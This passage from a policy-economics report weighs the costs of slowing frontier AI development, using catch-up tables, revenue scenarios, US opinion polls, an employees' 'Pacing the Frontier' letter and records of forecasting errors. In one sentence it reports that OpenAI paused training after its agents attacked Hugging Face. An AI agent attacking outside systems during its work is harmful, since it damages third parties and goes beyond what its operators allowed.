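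A partial slowdown is different because the leader keeps producing new things to copy, but more slowly. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and runs at half speed for a year. The follower's independent work continues at full speed, but any progress that relies on the leader also slows by half. The table measures progress in months of work at full speed.

| Share of follower's progress that relies on the leader | Follower's progress in a year | Lead after a year |
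|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 2 months |
| Half | 9 months | 5 months |
| All | 6 months | 8 months |

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese models' progress comes from copying American ones, but the share is probably well below 100%. Kimi K3 beat every American model on a test of web page design, which is hard to do by copying alone, and Chinese companies have had to find more efficient methods because they have fewer chips. But scaling01 finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation may explain part of this, though developers can also catch up faster because the leader has already shown what works. A widening gap after the crackdown on copying would be evidence of dependence on copying only if chip controls had not tightened at the same time.

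### Companies that held back

Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by mid-2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, along with whatever revenue and public attention that would have brought.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did not ruin the company, which earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. An earlier launch might have made Anthropic larger still, or might have damaged its reputation if the product wasn't ready. The effect on the industry is just as uncertain. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, OpenAI might have hurried out a competitor, so the wait may have postponed the commercial race by a few months, though it did not prevent it.

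In a more recent example, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available in April 2026 only to selected organisations, mainly for defensive cybersecurity. About nine weeks later it released Fable 5, which scaling01 considers almost as capable and probably a smaller version of Mythos with more safety training. Most customers therefore waited about two months for similar capabilities.

Most of this wait fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion. If an open release would have raised that by 10%, the restriction cost about $1.2 billion. The true figure could be close to zero, because a company short of compute might have had to serve fewer customers on its other models. Anthropic also kept its rank despite the restriction, with Artificial Analysis still placing Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

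Mythos also affected policy before most people could use it. IFP's August proposals use "Mythos moment" as shorthand for a sudden jump in capability. That influence may have come from the model's hacking ability rather than from Anthropic's decision to restrict it.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. It had never announced a pause under this promise, so there is no lost revenue to measure. The withdrawal shows that Anthropic no longer wanted to risk having to stop while its competitors continued. It also weakens the hope, based on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that one company's commitment will slow the others. Competitors have little reason to respond to a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes costly.

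None of these cases has a good comparison. Companies choose when to hold back, and are more likely to do it when they have a comfortable lead, too little compute or a product that isn't ready. They may therefore lose less than a company that a government forced to wait. A fairer test would compare two similar companies when something unrelated to their business, such as a slow safety review, delayed only one of them.

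### What a six-month delay would cost

A rough calculation can separate the revenue a laboratory loses by delaying a model from the extra revenue it loses if its rivals don't delay. Suppose a laboratory earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, and delays its next model by six months. If its rivals also delay, its revenue stays flat for two quarters and then grows at the rate it would have without the delay. If they don't, its revenue falls to 90% of the starting level in the first quarter and 80% in the second, then grows at the same rate from that lower level.

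| Quarterly growth | Two-year revenue without a delay | Lost if rivals wait | Lost if rivals don't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $214 billion | $36 billion (17%) | $70 billion (33%) |
| 20% | $337 billion | $100 billion (30%) | $146 billion (43%) |
| 40% | $819 billion | $396 billion (48%) | $479 billion (59%) |

At 20% growth, waiting costs a company $46 billion more if its rivals don't wait too. But the growth rate affects the cost more than rivals' choices do, and it is hard to predict, as the recent slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI show.

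The table probably overstates the loss, because customers would keep finding new uses for existing models. If revenue still grew by 10% a quarter during a joint wait, and by 20% afterwards, the loss would fall from $100 billion to $52 billion. Lost profit would be smaller than lost revenue if the laboratory could buy less compute, though long-term contracts would limit that saving.

Counting only two years of revenue also makes a joint delay look worse than it would to a long-term investor. At the 10% return used earlier, delaying all of a company's future profits by six months lowers their value by only about 5%. If the company also permanently lost a fifth of those profits to rivals, their value would fall by about 24%. For such an investor, the main danger is a lasting loss of customers rather than the delay.

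That danger depends on the nearest competitor, which for an American company is usually another American company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's index in April, and Fable 5 scored 160 in June. With scores this close, a company that waited six months alone would probably fall behind its American rivals while the United States was still ahead of China. A rule that made all American companies wait would prevent most of that loss, except for customers who switched to foreign models.

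## Surveys, open letters and forecasting records

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow it. Neither group has said how much a slowdown should cost. Forecasters have mostly underestimated both AI spending and AI progress, so their predicted dates and budgets need wide margins of error.

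### Public opinion on pace

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

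Earlier polls had similar results. Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) also asked about AI's advance. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters about the use of AI, not its advance.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
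| Fox News | January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

These results show a stable majority but no clear trend. The share answering "too slow" is four times as high in the AP-NORC poll as in Pew's, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. The gap between the parties is less stable. In a YouGov poll from around 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced Republicans, though the questions also differed between the polls.

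People who say "too fast" may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or a data centre near their home rather than frontier training. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

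The questions about pace also don't mention what slower AI would cost. The closest comparison is a Politico poll about local data centres, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Support for a new data centre nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% at $50 a month. This measures what people would pay for more AI infrastructure, not less, but it shows how much a small cost can change opinions. A slowdown that cost 1% of US GDP would cost about $70 per person each month. If a poll mentioned that cost, support for slowing down might be far lower than 64%.

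All these polls cover only Americans, so they are weak evidence of support for an international agreement.

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That figure includes both people who want a few extra months of safety work and people who want a ban. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey.

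### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,273 verified signatures after two days, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and later reached 1,386. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

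The signers ask the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

The signers do not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. The statement sets no threshold, speed limit, budget or date, and commits the signers' employers to nothing. People with different views could sign it because it is so vague. In comments published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI says the world must coordinate to slow the race, while Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence,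 warns a badly designed system could make things worse.

Some signers and companies have since endorsed the letter or gone further. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow capability gains. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement in which OpenAI expects that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

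The signers work with unreleased models and can see how much research AI already does, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments could enforce a slowdown or what it would cost the economy. IFP criticises the letter for giving no specific justification for its claims. In its own review, IFP found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving quickly towards automated research, but concluded that the case for serious risks and for pacing development rests more on qualitative arguments.

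The signers also chose themselves, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees think. If the companies had 20,000 eligible employees, 1,386 signatures would be 7% of them, and the other 93% might disagree, fear for their careers or not have seen the letter. Financial interests could encourage or discourage signing. Many employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, but regulation might also protect large companies from new competitors.

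It is better evidence that rival companies might cooperate. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he signed to help establish common knowledge that AI companies may need to coordinate. A developer that would pause only if its rivals did has more reason to prepare for a joint pause once those rivals' senior staff have publicly supported one.

### Forecasts of spending

Financial analysts badly underestimated AI spending two years in a row. According to Longterm Wiki's *Projecting Compute Spending*, they expected capex to grow by about 20% in both 2025 and 2026. For each year, the table applies that rate to the previous year's actual spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

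| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex with 20% growth | $274 billion | $459 billion |
| Actual capex, or October guidance | $382 billion | $720–740 billion |
| Forecast too low by | 28% | 37% |
| Share of world GDP, forecast | – | 0.36% |
| Share of world GDP, October guidance | – | 0.57% |

Different treatment of finance leases could change these percentages by several points but could not close the gap.

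Analysts' forecasts were too low even over short periods. Shortly before Amazon and Alphabet gave their first guidance for 2026, analysts expected Amazon to spend $150 billion and Alphabet about $120 billion. By October the guidance was $220 billion for Amazon and about $200 billion for Alphabet. The four largest companies also underestimated their own spending, and raised their combined guidance by about 14% between January and October. Some of the extra money went on higher component prices, so the spending forecasts were further off than forecasts of computing power would have been.

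In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected yearly AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The projection looked extreme at the time, but it was too low. Goldman Sachs's estimate for 2026 is about twice his, so investment reached the trillion-dollar level about a year earlier than he projected.

These errors suggest that the GDP share in 2027 could be well above current forecasts. S&P's Visible Alpha forecast for that year is $1.2 trillion, or 0.89% of world GDP. If it is too low by the same proportion as the 2026 forecast, spending would be about $1.9 trillion, or 1.4%. That estimate is probably too high, because analysts have already raised their growth forecast from 20% to 52% and the largest companies can no longer pay for everything from their own earnings.

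A forecasting record from two boom years also can't show how well analysts would predict the end of the boom. The telecoms boom left companies using less than 3% of their dark fibre capacity by 2002, according to Longterm Wiki. A similar overestimate of AI demand could make today's forecasts too high.

### Forecasts of capability and revenue

The best recent review of AI forecasts is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It compares 18 months of progress with predictions by Todd himself, AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but also underestimated it.

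In the table below, FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of programming. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
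| Time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks using AI at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
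| Frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | $108–138 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter |

Todd's test-score forecasts were higher than most. He blames his errors partly on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which often led him to predict a speed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly steady exponential growth changes a test score. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, the same pace later takes it from 10% to 20% in six months, not to 12%.

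The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of that difficulty in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

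However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Very capable models can therefore arrive well before their benefits show up in national statistics. A short delay might reduce output only slightly at first, even if it postponed much larger gains later.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd finds that their forecasts would have done well if readers had assumed that events predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions correct by September. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site grades a few prominent claims against strict deadlines, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a failure,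 while Todd looks mainly at how far forecasts were from the actual pace.

Todd's review covers only 18 months, and many of its measures are tests that developers may aim to improve on. The gap between test scores and GDP suggests that real-world effects may not all arrive equally early.

### Timeline forecasts and their revisions

Forecasts of very advanced AI have moved by more than a decade within a year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions as a 2022 survey. According to VentureBeat, respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the earlier survey.

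More recent forecasts often focus on automated AI research, which could come much sooner. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In a simple model from the research organisation METR, AI automates over 99% of research tasks by 2032. Most forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel were for far slower progress than the company leaders expect.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in April 2025. It revised its timelines in December 2025 and in April and August 2026, and it stresses that its revisions go in both directions. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. *AI 2027* described its authors' single most likely path, which was earlier than their median forecast.

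### How forecast errors change the value of a delay

A slowdown buys more time if it starts long before the capability it is meant to delay. For a rule that reduces the speed of progress to a fraction v of full speed:

Time gained = time left at full speed × (1 ÷ v − 1)

If a rule halves the speed of progress, the time gained equals the time that was left when the rule began. The table compares the two dates for automated research, assuming each falls at the end of its year.

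| Rule starts in January | Time gained if automation was due in 2028 | Time gained if automation was due in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 2029 | none | 4 years |
| 2030 | none | 3 years |

A government that relied on the 2032 forecast and spent two years preparing would gain four years if the forecast was right. If the company leaders were right, its rule would take effect too late. The benefit of a complete one-year pause depends less on the date, because it gains one year in either case as long as it starts in time.

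Starting early also delays useful AI. If automation is due in 2032, a rule that begins in 2028 would cause a five-year delay, possibly far longer than safety researchers need. Capability thresholds like those IFP proposes avoid the need to choose a date, but governments would still have to build the tests and enforcement tools beforehand. They might get little warning, since OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years before the median researcher expected one.
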